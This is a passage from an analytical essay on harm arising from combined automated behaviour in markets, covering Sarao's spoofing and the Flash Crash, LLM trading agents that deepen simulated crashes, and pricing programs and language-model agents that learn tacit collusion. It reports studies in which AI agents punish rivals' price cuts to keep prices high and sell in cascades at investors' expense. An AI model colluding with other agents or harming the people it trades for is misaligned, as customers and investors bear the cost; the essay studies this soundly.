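As part of his settlement, Sarao admitted the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). From 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May, his program kept five or six very large sell orders in the market. It normally held such orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, where they were unlikely to lead to a trade, and that day it changed them more than 19,000 times as the price moved. They made up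 between 20% and 29% of all displayed sell orders. By 2:40 they totaled 3,600 contracts, almost as many as all the buy orders. He then switched the program off, just before the steepest fall, but kept placing other fake orders by hand until 2:45.

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. Aldrich and colleagues think Sarao was probably not a cause of the crash under this test. In their data, sell orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relation to what the price did next. They add that even if his orders did trigger the crash, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They concede that some trading programs may have been watching distant orders and withdrawn because of them, which nobody can now rule out.

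The consent order goes less far than the headlines about Sarao. It finds that he contributed to an extreme imbalance of orders and notes that regulators had linked such an imbalance to the crash. He agreed to the findings, so no trial tested that link. Aldrich and colleagues have the better evidence on what caused the crash, but it gives him no defence for the spoofing itself.

The order treats what he did on 6 May 2010 as price manipulation, which was already illegal. It counts violations of the specific ban on spoofing only from July 2011, when that ban took effect.

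Sarao had to pay a $25.7 million penalty and give up $12.9 million in profits, and the court banned him from trading for life. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He had originally faced 22 charges with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he had spent four months in a London jail and that the judge added only a year of home detention, largely because he had helped prosecutors with other cases.

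These penalties were for years of manipulation, not just for the day of the crash. Like Adam, who knowingly added his solvent to the lake, Sarao was guilty of his own manipulation but not responsible for all of the $1 trillion that briefly disappeared.

### Who answered for the rest

No regulator appears to have sanctioned Waddell & Reed for the sale. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, called it the moment the markets "went into shock", but he also wrote in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that "there was no one culprit".

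Waddell & Reed had defended itself within days of the crash. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes its argument that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis while the market fell, and that the market normally absorbs trades the size of its own easily. According to InvestmentNews' *Waddell & Reed*, the firm also said regulators' comments showed it was a "bona fide hedger" with no intention of disrupting anything.

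The firm could still have been negligent. CME stressed that other traders did not know the total size of the sale, but Waddell & Reed did. Everyone in the E-mini market can also see the buy and sell orders near the current price, so the firm could have seen that buyers were disappearing while its program still had tens of thousands of contracts to sell. It could have stopped the program at any time, and it had sold the same amount much more carefully before. These facts make a reasonable case that the firm was careless, although a careful firm might have expected to get a bad price without expecting Accenture shares to trade at a cent.

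The fast traders are harder to fault. No one in the E-mini market was obliged to keep offering to buy, so traders who stopped were within the rules, and none of them knew what the others were about to do.

CME was in a stronger position than any trader because it ran the shared platform and wrote many of its rules. In its reply, it made a compliance defence: it listed its credit controls, limits on order size, price safeguards and automatic pause, and said that all of them had worked as designed. That may well be true, but the program sold in small orders, so a limit on the size of each order did not restrain the total sold. The pause did restrain the whole market, but only after almost all the buyers had gone.

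Some of the losses fell on people who had no say in these events. The exchanges cancelled only trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40, so someone whose stop-loss order had sold shares at half their earlier price got nothing back, even if the shares recovered minutes later, and the buyer kept the profit. Waddell & Reed's funds also lost money, because the firm had sold almost half its contracts while the market was collapsing.

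### New rules for everyone

Regulators and exchanges focused mostly on rules that apply no matter who is trading. The market already had circuit breakers that would stop all trading after a large enough fall, but as Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* points out, the crash never triggered them. Nasdaq and the other main exchanges soon agreed to a new rule that would pause trading in an individual covered stock if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes.

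From 2013 a system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced these pauses. It sets a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for the largest companies and 10% for most others. No trade can take place outside the band. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes so that buyers and sellers can return. The band is an aggregate limit because it bounds the combined effect of all orders on the price. It works without anyone deciding who is at fault, and it creates some slack in a tightly coupled system.

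The SEC also banned placeholder quotes, called stub quotes. Some stock traders, called market makers, had a duty to offer both to buy and to sell at all times. When they didn't want to trade, they met this duty by offering to buy at a cent or to sell at $100,000. Once every serious order had gone, these were the only prices left, so Accenture traded at a cent and Apple at almost $100,000. The market makers had obeyed the wording of a rule meant to ensure that somebody was always buying. The new rule requires them to keep their quotes within a set distance of the market price.

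A third change was the SEC's market access rule of November 2010. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange, including a limit on the customer's total exposure. But it covers stocks and other securities, so it would not have applied to Waddell & Reed's sale of futures. Even if it had, the sale might well have passed, because the firm was hedging part of a $75 billion portfolio and could easily afford the trade. The sale was dangerous because the market could not absorb it at that speed, and a limit based on one customer's finances does not measure that.

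The price bands faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when US stocks fell sharply at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs keep the price of such a fund in line with the value of the shares it holds, but they have difficulty doing so when trading in the fund or in some of those shares keeps stopping. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of the shares they held. The exchanges later revised the procedure for restarting trading after a pause.

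## Simulated markets of AI traders: sound decisions that fail together

Researchers can rerun a simulated market with or without any group of traders and measure the difference, whereas nobody can rerun the Flash Crash without Waddell & Reed's sale. In 2026, two teams used simulated markets to study AI traders, meaning AI agents that decide when to buy and sell. In both experiments, each AI trader's trades were permitted and mostly defensible, but together they moved prices far from what the asset was worth.

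### How alike are AI traders?

When many traders make unrelated mistakes, the mistakes mostly cancel out. One trader buys too much, another sells too much, and the price hardly moves. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether this holds for language models. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the recent trend, the volatility, analysts' views and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. They asked for five answers to each scenario and averaged them.

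They then split each model's trading into two parts. One part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the model buys, which pushes the price towards the true value. The other part, the residual, is everything the gap does not explain, such as a reaction to the price trend. A residual isn't always a mistake, since there can be good reasons to pay attention to a trend.

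Across the 21 pairs of the seven models, the residuals were more alike when the models were more capable, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading. Capability explained roughly half of the variation between pairs, while having the same developer made no significant difference. If that is right, a market doesn't become much safer when its traders buy their models from different companies.

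The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, because each model appears in six of them. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would make their answers look less like any other model's. Even if so, the capable models would still be trading alike.

### A risk that more traders cannot remove

Suppose there are N traders. Each one's residual has variance σ², a measure of how widely it swings, and any two residuals have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The price responds to the average residual. To find the variance of that average, add up the N separate variances and the covariances of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, each equal to ρσ², and divide by N²:

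Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks as traders join. The term ρσ² doesn't contain N at all, so it is a floor that no number of traders can lower. With σ² = 0.02, the results are:

| Number of traders | Unrelated residuals (ρ = 0) | Correlated residuals (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.01001 |

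Going from 10 traders to 1,000 removes 99% of the remaining variance if the residuals are uncorrelated, but only 9% if their correlation is 0.5. Ross and colleagues measured something close to the second case, with a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010.

A better model can raise the floor. Suppose an upgrade cuts each trader's variance from 0.02 to 0.015 but raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. Each trader is now steadier, but the floor has risen from 0.010 to 0.012. Testing one trader is enough to measure σ², but measuring ρ requires comparing at least two. Ross and colleagues conclude that a model could pass every standard evaluation while adding to this floor, and that "no current audit would detect it".

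### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Correlated trading isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also built a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. They filled it with traders that bought and sold at random, then replaced more and more of them with copies of one language model. The AI traders received a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. With each of the three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. When all the traders were AI, the average error was about 1.3 to 2.1.

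In another version, every AI trader read eight comments in every round that all claimed the estimate was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. The errors now grew with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times those in a market of random traders, who read nothing and so could not be misled. When the true value jumped to 120, the AI traders should have bought, but many sold. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction, compared with all of its orders when the comments were mixed.

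The results show that the same habit, trusting the available information, made the price more accurate in one market and much less accurate in the other. Testing how well a trader reasons from its information would not reveal that every other trader has the same bad information. The results do not establish that better models make worse markets, because each market contained copies of one model and three models are too few to reveal a trend. The test was also harsh, since real commentary is rarely unanimous, and a human trader might also have followed eight analysts who agreed.

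### A crash that AI traders made worse

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied a danger that can arise without false information. They asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, what they would do in 108 market situations. Each model held 300 shares and had a documented limit of 600. In response to falling prices alone, the OpenAI model never traded, while the Google model bought some of the dips and occasionally sold. The DeepSeek model tended to sell everything when the price had dropped sharply and its shares were worth less than it had paid. After a 6% fall, it did so 89% of the time.

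Selling can't break a limit on how many shares a trader may hold, and getting out of a losing position is a common precaution. It was also harmless when only one trader did it. In the simulated market, selling 300 shares in calm conditions lowered the price of a $100 asset by about 12 cents, and other traders who knew the asset's true value soon bought the shares.

Wang and Saxena then created a crash about the size of the one in 2010. A program with no connection to the AI traders sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, and the price fell 9.2% before recovering. When they repeated the runs with 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's answers, the price fell 17.3% on average. The program's selling put some agents at a loss, so they sold, which lowered the price and put more agents at a loss. With 800 agents, the price fell 23.7%.

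The agents could also turn a minor disturbance into a crash. A slower program of 120,000 shares lowered the price by only 2.6% on its own, but with 300 DeepSeek agents present, the price fell by at least 5% in 94% of runs.

The investors who owned the agents bore much of the cost. In the larger crash, 400 agents sold 66% of their investors' shares at least 5% below their true value. These investors had done nothing unusual apart from letting an agent trade for them, and they ended up 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares.

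The choice of model made a large difference. In the larger crash, 400 Google agents deepened the fall only to 10.8%, and 400 OpenAI agents had no effect. The owner's instructions also mattered. When Wang and Saxena gave the OpenAI agents five different investor personalities, including a momentum trader that sells falling assets, the fall grew from 9.2% to 12.7%, so a developer that had tested the model with one neutral instruction would have found it safe.

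### Limits that worked and one that backfired

Wang and Saxena tested two controls that work without input from the language model. An automatic halt blocked new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an abnormally sharp fall within one minute. A hard loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position, and capped its holdings at 300 shares. They compared these controls with the price bands that US exchanges adopted after 2010. The table gives the average of the deepest falls. Every row but the first used 400 DeepSeek agents.

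| Conditions | Larger crash | Smaller disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI traders | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| No controls | 17.3% | 6.7% |
| Exchange price bands | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Hard loss limits | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Automatic halt | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Halt and loss limits | 9.2% | 2.6% |

The halt, like the exchanges' price bands, is an aggregate limit. The loss limit applies to one agent at a time, but it works by taking sellers out of a falling market. Both limits have drawbacks. For example, even in an hour with no shock, the halt stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Google agents 2.4 times.

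A small change to the loss limit made it sell an agent's shares instead of stopping the agent from trading. When every agent had one of these stop-loss orders at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales pushed more agents past theirs. In the larger crash, the price fell by more than half in every run, even with the automatic halt switched on, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the halt.

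A careful broker might require a stop-loss for every AI trader. A stop-loss is sound for one trader but would be ruinous if 400 had the same threshold. The documented limit would then be the main cause of the harm, and checking whether each trader had obeyed it would not reveal the problem. The party that imposed it on all of them would have a weak compliance defence because, unlike any single trader, it knew that they all had the same threshold.

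### Do AI traders really herd?

An experiment by two economists at the US Federal Reserve seems to suggest the opposite. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of 32 human finance professionals but replaced the humans with four language models. Each trader received a private clue about whether an asset was worth a lot or a little, and could see what earlier traders had done. A trader was herding if it ignored its clue to follow the crowd.

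The AI traders based their decisions on their own clue 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They disregarded it because of other people's trades in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the humans, and when the AI traders did so, they tended to trade against the crowd. Hansen and Lee therefore think that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders (2025)* also reports that AI traders kept prices closer to true value than people do and produced no large bubbles, but varied less from one another.

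These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee studied imitation and explicitly left aside the possibility that traders act alike because they use similar models. Traders can move together without copying anyone if they have the same information and interpret it the same way. Confidence in one's own information becomes dangerous if everyone's information is the same. In the experiment, the models also made very few rational decisions when the colour red stood for a good clue and green for a bad one. A market full of traders with this shared quirk could go wrong all at once, even if none of them followed the others.

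### What the simulations cannot tell us

The simulations show that AI traders can cause harm in combination, but not how likely they are to do so. Both simulated markets had one asset with a known true value and a simple rule for how orders move the price. Real markets have many connected assets, and firms change their strategies after losing money.

The size of the crashes also depends on how easily the market absorbs sales. When Wang and Saxena doubled the buying power of the traders who knew the true value, the larger crash fell to 4.6% without AI traders and 8.6% with 400 of them. The effect appeared in every variation they tried, but a crash of 8.6% is much less alarming than one of 17.3%.

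Most of Wang and Saxena's agents also relied on the model's earlier answers instead of running it live. For each decision, the simulation looked up how often the model had sold in a similar situation, based on nine answers, and used that frequency as the probability that the agent would sell. They did run live agents in one test, in which a fake headline started the selling, and the market crashed as often as the simpler method had predicted. But that test used the OpenAI model, so it doesn't directly confirm what DeepSeek's model would do in a market that its own sales were pushing down.

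This kind of research also often simplifies trading. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested AI agents' trades, and only 47 explicitly reported trading costs.

It is also unclear how many AI traders real markets have. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the committee found little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI for core trading and investment decisions. Ordinary investors may be adopting AI faster. Wang and Saxena cite the US broker Robinhood as having reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026.

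### Who could know about the danger?

An agent that sells at a loss looks cautious to its investor. Finding the danger requires studying many traders together, and the parties able to do this hold different pieces of information.

A model's developer can run thousands of copies in a simulated market before release, and can change how the model reacts to a falling price. But the developer doesn't know what its customers own, and may not know what they have told their agents to do. If Ross and colleagues are right that models from different companies behave alike, the developer would also need to test its model alongside its competitors'.

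A broker knows its customers' holdings and sees their orders. The controls Wang and Saxena tested need only prices and positions, so a broker could apply them without understanding the model. The SEC's market access rule already requires brokers to check orders for shares, but a customer selling 300 shares she owns would pass any check on her finances. The broker would have to look at all its AI traders together, and it would still miss those at other brokers.

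Exchanges see every order on their own platforms and can stop trading for everyone, but an order doesn't normally reveal which model chose it. Supervisors can ask all the other parties for what they know. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still lists examining many agents at once as an unsolved problem. It also notes that US guidance to banks on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, leaves out AI agents. The EU's securities regulator holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others, which makes it clear whom to approach about one faulty algorithm but helps less when 400 algorithms cause harm together while each works as intended.

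If a crash happens among one broker's customers, the broker seems the best candidate for blame, because it could see their combined trades and had the power to stop the crash. When the crash is spread across many brokers, nobody has both that view and that power unless a supervisor collects the data. Before 2026, a broker could have said that nobody had foreseen such a crash, but that excuse is weaker now that researchers have published a mechanism for it and officials have warned of it.

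### Official warnings in 2026

The Bank of England's committee gave an economic reason not to leave the problem to trading firms. A firm gains from using AI agents, but other people bear much of the harm if markets become more prone to sharp movements. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it was testing whether AI agents could amplify a sell-off by herding, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

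In her June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that regulators must ask whether each firm uses its models well and "whether the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours". She raised the possibility of a kill switch for the whole market, and thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on a simulation of AI portfolio managers. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) aims to find the conditions that make these managers' decisions more or less correlated. Such a test could measure ρ before a crash occurs.

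In November, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, had also warned that AI traders could collude.

On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman. They pointed out that brokers let customers connect AI agents to their accounts but say they do not control, supervise, monitor or audit those agents. The brokers have chosen not to do so, even though they already have the data they would need to monitor their customers' combined trades.

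In the letter, the members asked 13 questions, including what liability an AI developer has when its agent trades for an investor, and whether a broker is excused from any of its duties when the customer uses another company's agent. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents trained on similar data would herd, and whether Congress needed to pass new laws. They wanted answers by 31 July.

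## Pricing software: high prices without an agreement

Programs that set prices for shops track one another's prices, and some learn that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. Customers then pay more, even though the sellers have made no agreement with one another.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If the owners agree to charge €1.90 a litre, they break competition law almost everywhere. But if each owner reads the other's sign and decides that a price cut would only start a price war, both could charge €1.90 without breaking any law. Economists call this tacit collusion. The main US ban on price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires some form of agreement, so high prices alone do not prove a violation.

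Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, mention two reasons for this tolerance of tacit collusion. A remedy is hard to devise, because a judge can order the owners to stop phoning each other but can't sensibly order them to ignore the prices posted across the road. People also seem to be bad at colluding tacitly. In early laboratory experiments, two human sellers often managed it, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did, though some later experiments found more tacit collusion.

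Each station is allowed to charge the price it does. If only one of them charges €1.90, drivers can cross the road to the other, so most of the harm depends on both prices, which makes it combined harm from interaction.

### How two programs learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues put two pricing programs in a simulated market, where they sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, each program simultaneously chose one of 15 prices. The programs had access to the previous period's prices but could not exchange messages. They had been given no information about how demand worked and no instruction to cooperate.

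The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each kept a table that estimated how much profit a price would eventually bring in a given situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry it had just tried:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

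In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The learning rate is the weight given to new experience, and the discount factor is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. Because of δ, a program can learn that a price that earns a high profit now leads to low profits later. The programs chose prices at random at first, then experimented less and less.

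To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used an index:

index = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when every firm charges the price that maximizes its current profit, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what the firm would earn if a single owner set all the prices. If each petrol station would earn €100 a day under competition and €200 under a single owner, but actually earns €185, the index is (185 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.85.

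The programs' index averaged 0.85 over 1,000 repetitions of the main experiment and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether the high profits only meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched what happened next. Before the cut, both programs had settled in many sessions on a price of 1.78, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92. The profits below are calculated from the paper's demand formula, scaled to 100 potential customers.

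1. One program cuts its price to 1.58 while the other stays at 1.78. The first program's profit rises from about 32 to 35.
2. In the next period, the other program cuts its price to about 1.54. The first program, which is now choosing for itself again, charges about the same. Each earns about 25.
3. Both programs raise their prices gradually. In most cases the punishment is over within five to seven periods.

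The program that cut its price made a one-time gain of 3, then lost 7 in the next period alone. Such cuts reduced its long-run profits by 3–4%.

A much smaller cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, led both programs to drop their prices to about 1.55. Programs that were just drifting back to their usual price would not be expected to go lower first. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory, so they could not punish price cuts, profits fell almost to the competitive level. These results are good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high. The index was still 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, so the programs did better than the human sellers in the early experiments.

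### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

One objection is that Q-learning is too slow. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. If a period lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise long before learning ended, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. To test the second idea, they paired programs that had each learned with a different partner. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, because each original pair had developed its own way of coordinating. It recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. This supports their reply, but relearning still took tens of thousands of periods, which is a long time for a shop.

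In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in several ways at about the same time. Roughly 30% of stations had changed in this way, mostly in mid-2017.

A station might buy software because its local market is already changing, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on whether the brand's headquarters had adopted the software, since that decision is less likely to depend on any one station's local market.

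Margins, the gap between the wholesale and retail price, rose only at stations with local rivals. In places with exactly two stations, Assad and colleagues reported in their 2020 working paper, margins did not change when only one station adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. A margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, would become a little over 10 cents.

If the software had raised margins by judging demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too. The pattern therefore fits tacit collusion, and drivers paid more. But the data do not show how the programs worked or whether neighbouring stations bought them from the same supplier. A shared supplier would make the case less like one of two independent sellers and more like the rental cases in the United States.

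### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need long training in the market because it already has general knowledge of business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) opened this line of research by putting GPT-4 in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that the rival was also a program.

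Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. One warned the agent not to undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level under the profitability warning. Under the other version, profits averaged 28.6, about 55% of the way from the competitive level of 22.3 to the monopoly level of 33.75. A merchant could easily write either instruction without thinking of collusion.

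The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Their notes rarely mentioned price wars, but nearly every mention was about avoiding one. When Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence of this kind, the agent charged more. It charged less when they inserted a plan to undercut the rival instead. Each change moved the price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so avoiding a price war is part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

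Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents less patient by telling them that earlier profit was always better than later profit, which should weaken the threat of future punishment. But prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instruction that had produced the highest prices. Average profit was 27.19, which gives an index of (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43. GPT-5.2 set lower prices than GPT-4 had with the same instruction, but they were still well above the competitive level.

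### How easily the high prices break down

In most of these experiments, the sellers were nearly identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested sellers that differed, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to care about long-term profit, while "short-sighted" ones cared only about the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
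|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results make the earlier experiments less alarming. A market with five sellers, or with different kinds of software, may stay fairly competitive without help from regulators. But the danger is greatest in markets like the two-station ones in Germany, and three agents raised prices even more than two did. Using models of different sizes didn't keep prices down either, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Real firms also may not differ much in patience, since most would presumably tell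 their software to pursue long-run profit.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied an even more competitive market, where products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs ended up near the competitive price, but one common type kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found an index above 0.77 for Q-learning with identical products. Prices therefore depend on the choice of program as well as the type of market.

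For language models, the result depended on how the seller had connected the model to the market. Agents that chose a new price every period, with a full record of their rival's prices, kept prices high. In an arrangement that was cheaper to run, the model received only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose a set of prices with a probability for each. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the model and its instructions is not enough, because these engineering decisions can also determine the outcome.

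The evidence is mixed on whether a seller can prevent collusion by telling its agent not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In that experiment, a ban in the instructions could fail when collusion was profitable, while external monitoring and penalties reduced collusion.

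### RealPage: software that pooled rivals' data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters and US authorities accused the company and many large landlords of fixing rents. According to the Justice Department, which sued in 2024, landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and the software used that information to recommend rents to their competitors.

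If so, the landlords did not need to talk to one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which each competitor deals with the same intermediary, knowing that the others do too. RealPage and the landlords could answer that the software only made recommendations, which landlords were free to reject. But a landlord who hands over private data and receives advice based on competitors' data is doing more than looking at competitors' public prices.

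The renters' class action ended in a $359,925,000 settlement with many of the defendants, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund covers people who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025 at properties licensed to use the software. The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices, but they deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that a federal court had approved the deal.

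Landlords have also been settling the government's case in North Carolina. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that LivCor, owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay $7 million in penalties. Another landlord, Willow Bridge, also settled, according to Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*.

In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage itself. The settlement would stop RealPage's software from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would require any private data used to train it to be at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this remedy, since prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level when one agent had less data about its rival.

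These settlements don't establish that sharing a supplier is illegal, and they make RealPage an uncertain example of harm within the rules. If the accusations are true, the landlords used the software to break a documented limit, the ban on price-fixing.

### The state laws of 2025

Two large states responded to such software with new laws. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

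New York's law applies only to rental housing and targets software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents. Landlords can be liable if they knowingly or recklessly follow such recommendations, so a landlord who never asks where the recommended rents come from may still be liable.

Both laws focus on shared pricing tools, so neither seems to cover two shops whose separate programs set prices using publicly visible prices. If the shops happened to use the same company's language model, California's definition might apply, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

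### Who should answer when nobody agreed?

The hardest case is two merchants who each tell their own program to maximise long-run profit. They share no data, have no common supplier and intend no collusion. If the programs keep prices high, customers lose money, yet no one has broken a limit and a test of either program alone would find nothing wrong. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues point out in *Institutional AI* (2026) that such collusion can arise because each agent successfully pursues the goal it was given.

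The merchants are the natural candidates for responsibility because they chose the software, can switch it off and keep the extra profit. But they don't know that the software could lead them into collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would do this to a seller, it answered that it would not, and a small merchant who received that answer would have a good excuse.

A large company has a weaker defense, because it can afford to test its program against copies of itself and against other programs. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior US antitrust official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that ran these tests and then chose the instruction that produced the highest prices would have an even weaker defense, because it would have intended the result. Intent can matter even when every step is permitted, as it did for JPMorgan's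 electricity bids.

The software's maker can run the same tests and has many customers to spread the cost over. It deserves part of the blame if it advertises a pricing tool and never checks what happens when two customers compete. But the maker of a general-purpose model may not know anyone is using it to set prices, and it doesn't control the engineering decisions that Bichler and colleagues found important.

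An online marketplace is better placed than either, because it sees all its sellers' prices and decides which products shoppers see first. Keppo and colleagues cite research on marketplaces that display lower-priced sellers more prominently, which makes undercutting more rewarding. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may have little reason to do this unless a regulator requires it. Petrol stations have no such marketplace, so only a competition authority can both watch all the prices and investigate.

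Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand suspected programs and test them in a simulation of the industry. This would be an advantage over cases against people, since nobody can rerun a manager's decisions. The test could show whether two programs punish price cuts, but under current law that would not by itself prove an agreement.

Legislators could make sellers repay the extra profit without proof of fault. In the petrol station example, each would owe €85 a day. But that figure depends on knowing that competition would have produced a profit of €100. Researchers can compute that profit in a simulation, but a court would have to estimate it for real stations, and an estimate that was too low would punish stations for being well run.

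## JPMorgan's electricity bids: punished for a strategy the market rules allowed

Two merchants whose pricing programs keep prices high may never have wanted that result, but JPMorgan's traders intended the result of their bids. In September 2010, they found a new way to bid California power plants into the electricity market. The bids lost money at market prices, but together they triggered compensation payments worth far more than the losses. The market's rules allowed nearly all of these bids. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets in the United States, accused the bank of manipulation, and in July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle.

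### How a power plant gets paid

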